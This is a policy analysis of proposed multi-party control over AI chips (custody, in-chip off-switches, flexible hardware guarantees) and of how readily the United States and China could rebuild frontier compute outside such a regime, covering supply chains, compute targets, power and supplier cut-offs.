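# Which States Could Rebuild Frontier AI Compute Outside Shared Control

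## What shared control of AI chips is, and what a state would need to replace them

Shared compute control is a proposed arrangement in which several parties must each consent before anyone can use a given stock of AI chips for large-scale work. These parties are called keyholders, and in most versions they are governments. The chips are AI accelerators, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend. No such arrangement exists in 2026. The idea comes from research on AI governance, and there are some circuit designs and draft treaties for it.

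Shared control is meant to address concerns about power as much as about accidents. Frontier models, the most capable of the day, come from organizations with hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and very few organizations have that many. A government that seized those chips, or a faction that seized the government, could use the world's best AI for surveillance, cyberattacks or weapons design without anyone else's consent. It could not do this if the chips ran only when other governments agreed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares shared control to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that controlled chips could provide guarantees about the balance of power between states, among other things.

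Shared control binds a state only while that state has no other chips. A governed chip is an accelerator that needs the keyholders' consent to run, and an unlocked chip is one that runs without it. A state rebuilds by obtaining enough unlocked chips, with the power and buildings to run them, to train and use a frontier model. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each make part of what goes into an accelerator, and China is trying to make all of it. Others, such as India, the Gulf states and Russia, would have to start from engineers, money, energy or smuggling. How long shared control would last depends on how hard it would be for each of these states to rebuild.

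### Two ways to enforce consent

The simpler way to share control of AI chips is custody, which means keeping every accelerator in a monitored data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and describes a regime of this kind, modeled on a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Inspectors have standing access to the chips, and tamper-proof cameras and meters on the power and network lines let them continuously check what the machines are doing. If doubt remains, the operator cuts the power, which is easy because the chips are all in one place.

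Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical feasibility and leave aside sovereignty, which is where custody is weakest. Every data center is on some state's territory, and the chips inside would still work if that state's soldiers seized it and expelled the inspectors.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a lock inside the chip, made of thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered across each accelerator. Each block performs a basic operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever holds the signing key. The keyholder signs a license valid only for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its wiring and, if the signature is genuine, raises the allowance.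 Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working. Nobody can reuse an old license, because the next random number will be different.

Ten thousand such blocks would cover about half a percent of the area of an H100, the Nvidia accelerator the field uses as a standard for comparison. Using so many improves security, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the ordinary circuits around them.

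The off-switch described so far has one owner. It becomes shared control when a license needs several signatures. Petrie introduces a quorum of independent parties mainly to guard against theft of the key, and leaves a full multi-party scheme to future work, but the mechanism would be the same for shared control. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so a keyholder who withheld a signature would stop the chips within days, wherever they were.

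Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would allow finer control than switching chips on or off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which an auditable "guarantee processor" monitors how the accelerator is used and a secure enclosure protects it against physical tampering. Keyholders could permit, say, training runs below a certain size and check compliance without seeing anyone's model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) specifies that the rules can change only when enough of the stakeholders named in advance approve. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival governments that don't trust each other's chips or engineers could use two guarantee processors in series, one from each bloc, with the device locking if their outputs differ.

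### How ready the hardware is

Custody could begin soon. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale and gives physical inspection the top rating, deployable now. Hardware off-switches are two steps lower, rated as still requiring research and development. Multi-party cryptographic control of training runs, the mechanism shared control most needs, gets the lowest rating, "speculative". It has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, who picks the signatories, or what should happen when a signatory fails to respond.

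Even a finished design would take years to deploy widely. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to build flexHEG hardware into all the leading accelerators, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier work. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years in all, so a serious start in December 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. The figures Ansari reports (18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years of rollout) fall in the later part of that range. Two quicker options are for a manufacturer to update existing chips' firmware to require periodic authorization, or for a third party to retrofit the chips with a guarantee processor, for instance in place of the network card. Both are easier to defeat by physical attack than a lock spread through the silicon.

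Lawmakers are working on much smaller steps. The Chip Security Act, still pending in the US Congress in November 2026, would make companies verify the location of exported accelerators. A trade association to which Nvidia belongs had called that "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's own representatives told a sponsor of the bill that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would not require a lock, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading it as requiring a kill switch. Nvidia has opposed hardwired kill switches outright, calling them "a permanent flaw beyond user control" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan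 bill* (James, 2026) describes a different bill, which would let the US Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train. One government would then control the switch, which is close to the opposite of shared control.

For the next several years, then, any real shared-control regime would depend on custody of the chips, perhaps with firmware locks added. Every accelerator sold in the meantime is unlocked.

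### How an accelerator gets made

A state that left the regime and wanted new chips would have to reproduce, or buy access to, one of the world's most specialized supply chains. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) describes that chain as spread across Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, among others.

Making an AI chip starts with design. Engineers lay out the circuits with specialized software and license some ready-made blocks from other firms. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, covers five major vendors, of which four are American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one, Huawei, is Chinese.

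The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Fabs build the circuits layer by layer, and the hardest step is lithography, which uses light to print the pattern. The most advanced processes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV lithography machines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose longer wavelength prints coarser patterns. Chipmakers can print finer patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and produces more defective chips. A fab with a poor yield, the share of chips that work, can use many wafers and spend a lot of money to produce few accelerators.

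Leading-edge logic refers to processor chips made on the most advanced processes in volume production. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of these chips. The other two important manufacturers outside China are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. An H100 has five or six stacks. Three companies make HBM at the scale frontier accelerators need: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

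The next step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and the memory into one working part. In the usual method, both are mounted on another slice of silicon that carries the connections between them. TSMC dominates this step as well. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC's process at comparable scale or yield, so a state with its own logic fab and its own memory could still be unable to combine them into working AI chips.

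Assembling the chips into servers is comparatively easy. Firms such as Supermicro and Dell combine four to eight accelerators with an ordinary processor, networking, storage and cooling. The servers then go into data centers, where the last input needed is electricity.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from this concentration that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex to hide. A state that has openly left shared control doesn't need to hide a fab, but its difficulty is that there are few suppliers and they would all know what the order was for.

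### The unit and the two targets

Accelerators differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the total in H100e is a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second, divided by the H100's peak, times the number of chips. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

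The H100e is a convenient but somewhat crude unit. It leaves out memory speed and size, the network between chips and software quality, and chips rarely reach their peak performance in practice. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the unit with a similar warning. The gap between computing power and useful capacity can be wide. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6 times. A state whose home-made chips have weak memory and immature software will be worse off than its H100e total suggests.

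One possible target for a state is a fixed amount of computing power, about 660,000 H100e, which is roughly what the American lab xAI (now SpaceXAI) had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives this figure as its median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, and compares it to xAI's total. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates xAI's total more directly at 615,000 H100e, with a range of 551,000 to 700,000, so the target is slightly high but still reasonable.

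xAI makes a good model for a state going it alone. It was the smallest of the five American labs with the most computing power (OpenAI, the largest, had about 1.74 million H100e), and yet it was training frontier models. It also owned most of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. A state cut off from foreign clouds would be in xAI's position.

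The other answer starts at the same 660,000 but rises as the leading labs grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Compounding those rates gives the following.

| End of year | Growing 3× a year (H100e) | Growing 4× a year (H100e) |
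|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.66 million | 0.66 million |
| 2026 | 2.0 million | 2.6 million |
| 2027 | 5.9 million | 10.6 million |
| 2028 | 17.8 million | 42.2 million |

The yearly quadrupling in the right-hand column probably cannot last. The five labs together had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, a little over a quarter of the world's stock. If their stock quadrupled every year while the world's total kept growing 2.6 times, they would be using every accelerator on Earth by the end of 2028. Tripling is the safer assumption, and it is still fast enough to outgrow a fixed target. Google's TPU shipments alone came to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, three times the fixed target.

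Which target matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that one government will gain a decisive lead over the rest, a state stuck at 660,000 H100e in 2029 is no great threat, since its rivals will have many times as much compute. The fixed target matters more for preventing anyone from building a system past some threshold of capability. That threshold gets easier to reach every year, because better algorithms let the same chips train a stronger model. The moving target also assumes that the governed stock keeps growing. If the keyholders agreed to freeze the stock, the target would stop moving for any state that left.

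### Where unlocked chips could come from

A state could get replacement chips in three ways. It could make new accelerators without locks at home, use chips made before locks existed, or buy from a maker outside the regime. Today, the last option would mean mainly Huawei, if China stayed out of the regime and had chips to spare.

Of these, the old chips are the easiest to overlook. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a regime would have to register and manage existing accelerators that lack flexHEG hardware. Nobody has a full list of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but had identified the facilities for only 15%. A state might keep some chips back when the regime began, but hiding enough to rebuild would be harder. Satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or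 10,000 H100e, so a state would have to split the fixed target among more than 60 sites to stay below that size. Training one model across so many sites is hard. Ansari cites decentralized training runs for models of up to 10 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

Old chips also lose value, but only when measured against the moving target. A generation drops out of frontier work after 2.7 to 3.9 years because faster ones arrive. The old chips still run, and a state content with the fixed target could keep using them until they broke.

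Where these chips are today gives some idea of who could seize them. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), the first census of its kind, sorted countries by the accelerators that large cloud companies keep there into a "Compute North" with chips fit for training, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with none. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a later Oxford census found accelerators in 132 of 225 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers). These 132 regions were spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training. The United States had 26 of the regions with accelerators, China 22 and the European Union 27.

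Those counts make Europe look stronger than it is, because they treat a region with a few thousand chips the same as one with a few hundred thousand. The census also covers only the public clouds of nine large providers, so it misses private sites such as xAI's. Still, it distinguishes hosting chips from controlling them. In the census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have data centers on their territory that a domestic company runs. All the other hosts would first have to take the chips from a foreign company.

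How useful a smuggled chip is depends on the kind of chip and the control regime. Before locks exist, a smuggled accelerator works as well as a legal one, which is how Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e could be useful in China. This remains true under a regime that controls only custody, where a chip diverted on its way to a monitored data center will run anywhere. But a smuggled chip with a lock in its silicon powers on with an allowance of zero and stays locked unless the keyholders sign for more, which they have no reason to do.

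How well the lock would hold against a government is uncertain. Petrie designed it mainly to stop a secret, non-state project with about a billion dollars, and treats defending against a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious goal. Ansari argues that governance hardware need only be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can see if someone has interfered with it. That standard is sensible for a state that wants to look compliant, but it would not stop one that has already left shared control. To stop such a state, Petrie and Aarne say, the enclosure must be able to permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker gets through.

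### Five factors, two conditions

Five factors affect whether a state could rebuild. The most important is its fabrication base, meaning which steps of the chain it can already carry out, on what process and in what volume. An old fab that makes chips for cars cannot start making leading-edge chips simply by switching products.

The next requirement is capital, and many governments could raise enough for the fixed target. In the largest American smuggling indictment, $2.5 billion worth of servers held about 141,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count, or nearly $18,000 for each. At that price, 660,000 H100e would cost about $12 billion, not much more than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Money spent on building fabs, however, does not reliably produce chips. Grunewald and Phenicie note that corruption and waste made China's main state fund for the industry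 less effective.

The third factor is talent, which money alone can't buy. It includes chip designers and AI researchers, but the scarce kind is hands-on fab experience, which people gain over years of working with the machines and can't get from documents. Even the leading chipmakers are affected by a lack of it. TSMC reached volume production in the 7-nanometer class in 2018, Samsung in 2019 and Intel only in 2021, though all three were rich and could buy the same tools.

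Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), 660,000 H100e would draw about 960 megawatts if all the chips were H100s, or about 545 megawatts if they were Nvidia's newer GB200s. Cooling and other overheads would add 10% to 70%. The total is roughly the output of one large power station, which every state considered here could supply. Meeting the moving target at the end of 2028 would take about 9 gigawatts on the tripling path, even if chips became twice as efficient as OpenAI's fleet was in 2025. Less efficient domestically made chips would raise both figures.

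The fifth factor is the ability to smuggle goods through brokers, shell companies, friendly ports and neighbors with lax checks. This includes machines, spare parts and materials as well as finished chips, and the parts may be more useful than the chips to a state trying to keep a fab running.

All five look different depending on what foreign suppliers do. Suppliers might keep cooperating, because the regime had collapsed or because they needed the state's business, or they might impose a supplier cut-off, in which foreign makers of chips, tools, materials and memory stop selling to the state and stop servicing its equipment. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe suggests a cut-off, since its default is to deny any transfer of accelerators or chipmaking equipment to a place outside it. The difference is greatest for a rich country with ample power and no fabs. If suppliers cooperated,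 it could order the whole fixed target for about $12 billion and wait for delivery. After a cut-off, it would have only the unlocked chips already on its soil and whatever it could smuggle in.

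## The United States: most of the world's AI compute, but foreign chips and tools

The United States has more AI computing power on its soil than the rest of the world combined. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the latest estimate, dates from October 27, 2026 and draws on customs records. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's estimates for May 2025 were about three-quarters and 15%, but those were based on GPU clusters, so comparing the two sets of figures gives little evidence of whether China's share has fallen.

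The fixed target of 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That implies a world stock of roughly 22 million H100e and an American share of about 16 million, or 24 times the fixed target. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower world total of 17.1 million, which would make the American share about 12 million. On either count, about one in twenty of the chips already in the country would be enough to meet the fixed target, if they were unlocked.

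American companies also own most of the world's AI chips, wherever they are. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. American companies design nearly all of the chips, too. Nvidia's account for over 60% of the total, according to Stanford HAI, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence sell most of the software for laying out circuits.

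The United States is much weaker in manufacturing, because TSMC fabricates most of these chips in Taiwan.

### What American factories make

TSMC has one advanced fab in production in the United States, in Phoenix, Arizona. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the fab has been in high-volume production since late 2024 on N4, a 4-nanometer-class process. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes its yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. The city has an interest in saying so. But Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that the fab was also contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026, which would be hard with poor yields.

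N4 is a useful process for a state that wants accelerators, because Nvidia designed both the H100 and its successor, Blackwell, for TSMC's 4-nanometer class. TSMC doesn't publish the fab's exact output. It gives only a general figure of tens of thousands of wafers a month for the whole campus, but in 2020 it planned for the first fab to make 20,000 a month. An H100 processor measures 814 square millimeters, so about 63 fit on a wafer. Even if only half worked, the processors for 660,000 H100s would take about 21,000 wafers, or roughly a month of the fab's planned output. Much of the fab's actual output now goes to Apple, which expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026.

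The later plants will use finer processes, but most of them are years from production.

| TSMC plant in Arizona | Process | Progress in 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | Producing | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Building finished, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Tools due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Site preparation in July | No date |
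| Fifth fab | Not announced | Groundbreaking on December 4 | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No date |

The date for the second fab is slightly earlier than TSMC had planned and comes from *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on the company's October earnings call. TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona in all. According to the City of Phoenix, Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and below when every announced fab is finished. For now, most of the plants TSMC plans are still in Taiwan, with 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years and five or six plants in all other countries.

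Intel is the only American company with its own leading-edge fabs. It began volume production on its 18A process in Arizona in late 2025, mainly for its own PC and server processors. Moving an accelerator from TSMC's process to Intel's would require redoing the chip's physical layout, which normally takes a year or more. Samsung has an older plant in Austin, Texas, and built a new one in nearby Taylor for 2-nanometer-class chips. In 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion order for chips from the Taylor plant. Samsung planned to start production there in 2026, so the plant can't yet be adding much capacity.

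Packaging is a bigger gap than logic. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report in 2025 that the first Arizona chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD had gone to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The best domestic substitute is the advanced packaging plant Intel has had in New Mexico since 2024, but an accelerator designed for TSMC's packaging would need changes to use it. The packaging company Amkor is building a plant in Arizona that it expects to open in 2028.

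High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the United States' weakest point. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* puts the two Korean makers' combined market share at about 85% and that of Micron, an American company, at 15%. But as of late 2026, almost none of the world's HBM is made in the United States. Micron has made its HBM in Taiwan and Japan, and its first new fab in Idaho is not due to produce memory before 2027. SK Hynix plans to stack and package HBM in Indiana from 2028, using memory chips from Korea.

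All of these factories also depend on imported machines. In December 2022 TSMC named six long-standing suppliers of tools for the first Arizona fab: three American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), two Dutch (ASML and ASM) and one Japanese (Tokyo Electron). The American firms make equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting layers, but no American firm makes an EUV lithography machine, and no fab can make chips on N4 or anything finer at a reasonable cost without one. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography prints on, comes mostly from Japanese companies.

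### What a national project could assemble

The best-known estimate of how much compute the US government could gather comes from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI. Berg and Ho assume that the government pools private AI resources into a national project and spends as large a share of national income on it as it spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak. They conclude that the government could have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, enough for a training run 10,000 times the size of the one that produced GPT-4.

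Berg and Ho estimate this scale in two ways. The first is based on the Apollo program, which at its peak took 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to about $244 billion a year today. Three years of that spending, on chips whose performance per dollar improves 30% a year, would pay for a 100-day training run of about 10²⁹ operations. The second extrapolates Nvidia's sales. They value the AI hardware then in the United States at $99 billion after depreciation, add an average of $230 billion a year, and assume that the American share of world compute stays the same. The 27 million comes from the second method and is in the same range as the result of the first.

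If the American stock was about 16 million H100e at the end of 2025 and grew 2.6-fold over the following year, like the world's, it passed Berg and Ho's estimate of 27 million around the middle of 2026. The comparison is loose because Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips, but spending has also exceeded their assumption. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, well over twice the Apollo rate. A national project today would mostly have to take control of chips that already exist. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling those chips would by itself give the project four to five times the compute of the largest single project.

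Their power estimate is harder to accept. They estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, and note that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027. But 7.4 gigawatts is only about 270 watts per H100e, and Nvidia's GB200 draws about 825 watts per H100e. At that rate the project would need 22 gigawatts before cooling. Much of the difference probably comes from their assumption that chips run at 40% utilization, since a chip doing 40% of its peak arithmetic still draws most of its full power. A project this large would be hard to put in one place, but it could still use chips where they are already installed, with their existing power supply.

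The estimate also assumes that Nvidia can keep buying chips from Taiwan and memory from Korea. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for starting such a project, would cut that supply. The figure of 27 million H100e is therefore a guide to what the United States could pool in normal times, not to what it could make if it were cut off from its suppliers.

### New chips while suppliers cooperate

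If the United States left shared control but TSMC, SK Hynix and its other suppliers kept selling to it, about ten days of deliveries would be enough to reach the fixed target. At 2.6-fold growth, the world would add about 35 million H100e in 2026, and about 2 million a month would go to the United States.

Under a custody regime, those deliveries would not need to change, and the government could have the fixed target within weeks of deciding to take it.

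Locks in the silicon would slow a rebuild. Manufacturers would have to use an older design without security blocks or remove the blocks from the current one, and TSMC would have to make new printing masks or retrieve the old ones. Then the wafers would have to go through the fab. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* mentions more than 1,000 manufacturing steps for the most advanced chips, and these take months. Six to nine months from the order to a working 660,000 H100e seems a fair guess, or less if Nvidia had kept an unlocked design in production for some permitted use.

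Spare capacity is scarce, so the government would have to displace other buyers. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the AI buildout in 2026 that will take years to relieve. The Defense Production Act would let the government put its own orders first at factories in the United States, ahead of Apple's in Phoenix, for example. Berg and Ho point out that Washington used the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, so the delay would be days or weeks. The act doesn't apply to a packaging plant in Taiwan, but with suppliers cooperating, the government wouldn't need it there.

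Buildings would not delay the project either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new American data center typically takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips, though OpenAI powered up the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, and xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four. A government in a hurry could replace the locked chips in existing data centers with unlocked ones.

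The United States could also reach the moving target. On the tripling path, that target is 17.8 million H100e at the end of 2028, equal to eight or nine months of American deliveries at the 2026 rate. Diverting those chips would be politically difficult, because companies that serve hundreds of millions of customers would go without new ones for most of a year.

### After a cut-off

A supplier cut-off would not affect the chips already in the United States. Their usefulness would depend on how the shared-control regime enforced consent.

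If it relied on custody, the government could expel the inspectors and keep everything. At the growth rates above, the American stock would be about 41 million H100e at the end of 2026, more than twice the moving target for the end of 2028 on the tripling path. The United States could go two years without new accelerators and still have more compute than any lab was likely to need to stay at the frontier.

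If the chips had locks that the government couldn't break, most of that stock would stop working within days and the government would have to manufacture replacements. Factories in Arizona could make the processors quickly, but 660,000 H100s also need at least 3.3 million stacks of HBM. Memory makers send their stacks to packaging plants, which are mostly in Taiwan, so few would be in the United States on the day of the cut-off. A government that planned its exit could stockpile them first, but the Korean suppliers would see an unusual order for millions of stacks as a sign that something was coming.

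There are two ways around the shortage, but neither is quick. Micron made one recent generation of HBM, HBM3E, without EUV lithography, so it could in principle move the process to the United States using older machines, though it would need a finished fab. The other option is to use accelerators that don't need HBM. The American company Cerebras sells a wafer-sized processor that keeps its working data in memory on the wafer. TSMC makes it on a 5-nanometer process closely related to Arizona's N4, but the design would need to be adapted to Arizona's line and made in far larger volumes than ever before.

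Judging by existing construction schedules, a new memory fab or packaging plant would take perhaps two to three years, even with the tools available. TrendForce (2026) relayed reports that TSMC had cut construction time for overseas fabs from about six quarters to four or five. Qualifying the production lines can take up to another year after the tools are in, according to an account republished by EMSNow. Plants already under construction would be ready sooner if their tools arrived before the cut-off. The second Arizona fab is receiving its tools now, while the third will be an empty building until September 2027.

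Meanwhile, the existing fabs would begin to deteriorate. Rhodium Group, discussing China, writes that lithography, deposition and etch tools would be at risk of degrading and eventually failing without their makers' service and parts. Tools in Arizona would face the same risk, though they would probably decline more slowly. Three of the six suppliers on TSMC's list are American and would keep working. The light source in ASML's EUV machines needs constant maintenance, but ASML makes it in San Diego and has many service engineers in the United States. The machines' mirrors, however, are made only in Germany. Photoresist is a more immediate problem because it keeps for months, not years, so a large stockpile would spoil.

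No public test shows how long a leading-edge fab can keep running in these conditions. Output might stay near normal for some months, then decline over the next year or two as engineers stripped some machines to keep others running, but a more precise guess is hardly possible. Part of the uncertainty is about skilled people. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, but the parent company in Taiwan owns the process and guards it closely. In the October call, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, discussed using capacity at Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk, and insisted that TSMC would have to operate any such factory.

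A United States with locked chips and no foreign suppliers might reach the fixed target in two to four years. It would fall far short of the moving target, which by then would have grown ten- to eighty-fold if it tripled every year.

### Whether shared control could bind the United States

The view that no regime could bind the state that hosts most of the chips and the people who design them is right about custody. If the United States expelled their inspectors, the other keyholders could at most refuse to sell it new chips, and it would already have enough for years.

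Locks weaken the argument but don't refute it. American companies would almost certainly design most of the locked accelerators, so they would know better than anyone where the security blocks were and how to disable them. They could also leave a flaw in the design for their government to use. Aarne and Petrie's proposal for two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, partly addresses this and would matter most for the United States. Whether or not the locks work, designers are of limited use without factories. Nvidia has never manufactured its own chips, and it currently can't get a finished accelerator from American plants alone.

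The opposite view is that this dependence gives America's allies a veto. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that no democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Rhodium Group's comparison of the United States and China supports them. It divides the technology behind AI into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and scores market shares in each for China and for a "G7+" bloc of the G7, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan and four other countries. The bloc dominates semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, while China dominates critical raw materials and leads in energy. Rhodium Group doesn't score the United States separately for semiconductors, but it stresses that American dominance in AI chips rests on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers in Asia and Europe. It considers China the only country that could credibly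 become highly self-sufficient across all eight layers.

China could join a cut-off too. It is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic materials on Rhodium Group's list, and its magnets go into chipmaking tools. Developing a new rare-earth mine elsewhere takes about eight years on average.

But the allies are in a poor position to use their veto. The United States has long cited the American technology in foreign machines as grounds for telling foreign companies where they may sell. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would push the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing advanced tools in China. An ally that cut off the United States would have to expect to be cut off in return, and it would lose American design software and tools as well as its largest customer. Most of these governments also rely on the United States for their defense. Epoch AI's October estimate that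 China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States is consistent with this, though it covers the whole economy and not AI chips in particular.

The allies still have real power over future chips, and it would be easiest to use before a break. With their governments' backing, TSMC and the Korean memory makers could refuse to build accelerators that lacked an agreed lock. This would take much less courage than a cut-off, because nobody would be attacking the United States and every customer would face the same rule. American plants could not replace these suppliers in time for the United States to avoid the rule.

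That opportunity will shrink. If plans hold, Arizona will make 3-nanometer chips in 2027, Micron will have new memory production in Idaho, and plants in Arizona and Indiana will be packaging chips and memory in 2028. Each step reduces what an ally could withhold, eventually leaving mainly EUV machines, their parts and some materials. The lock could not constrain the United States until locked chips had fully replaced unlocked ones, which would take until mid-2030 at the earliest. By then, the country may be able to make most of an accelerator at home.

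## China: a complete domestic chip industry, several years behind

China is the only country with a domestic company at every step of making an accelerator, from designing the chip to building the lithography machine. None of these companies leads the world at its step, and most still use foreign equipment. But they all answer to one government, so if China left shared control, it would keep its whole chip industry and need no one else's consent to make whatever chips that industry can produce.

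| Step | Gap to the leader | Output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design (Huawei) | 4 to 5 years behind Nvidia | About 1.5 million chips |
| Leading-edge logic (SMIC) | 3 to 5 years behind TSMC | Processors for about 1.1 million Ascend 950s |
| HBM (CXMT) | 3 to 4 years behind the Korean makers and Micron | Enough for about 240,000 Huawei chips |
| Advanced packaging (several firms) | No good estimate | About 1.5 million Ascends |
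| DUV lithography machines | About 20 years behind ASML | About five machines |
| EUV lithography machines | More than 8 years behind ASML | None |

### Huawei's accelerators

Huawei's main accelerator in 2026 is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950DT has HBM. The 950PR has slower and cheaper memory, probably similar to the kind in phones. This memory is good enough for processing a user's prompt but slows the chip when it generates the answer. Epoch AI, in a detailed study of Huawei's production, infers that the company split the line because it could not get enough HBM.

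Both versions of Huawei's 950 perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. With 4-bit numbers, which many companies now use to run finished models, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950. The 950 is even slower at 8-bit arithmetic than the chip it replaces, the 910C, which counts as about 0.8 H100e. TSMC made many of the 910C's processors, which Huawei obtained through a front company in 2024. The 950 depends much more on Chinese fabs, and Huawei made the 950's processors smaller so that more of them would work.

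The next chip, the 960DT, should match the H100. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026) reports a claimed speed of 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a launch in the first quarter of 2027, between four and five years after Nvidia's chip. *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (CEIAS, 2026), a summary from a Central European think tank, compares the best Chinese chips to Nvidia's of about five years ago. Senior Chinese executives at a trade fair in March put the lag in data center chips at five to ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years*.

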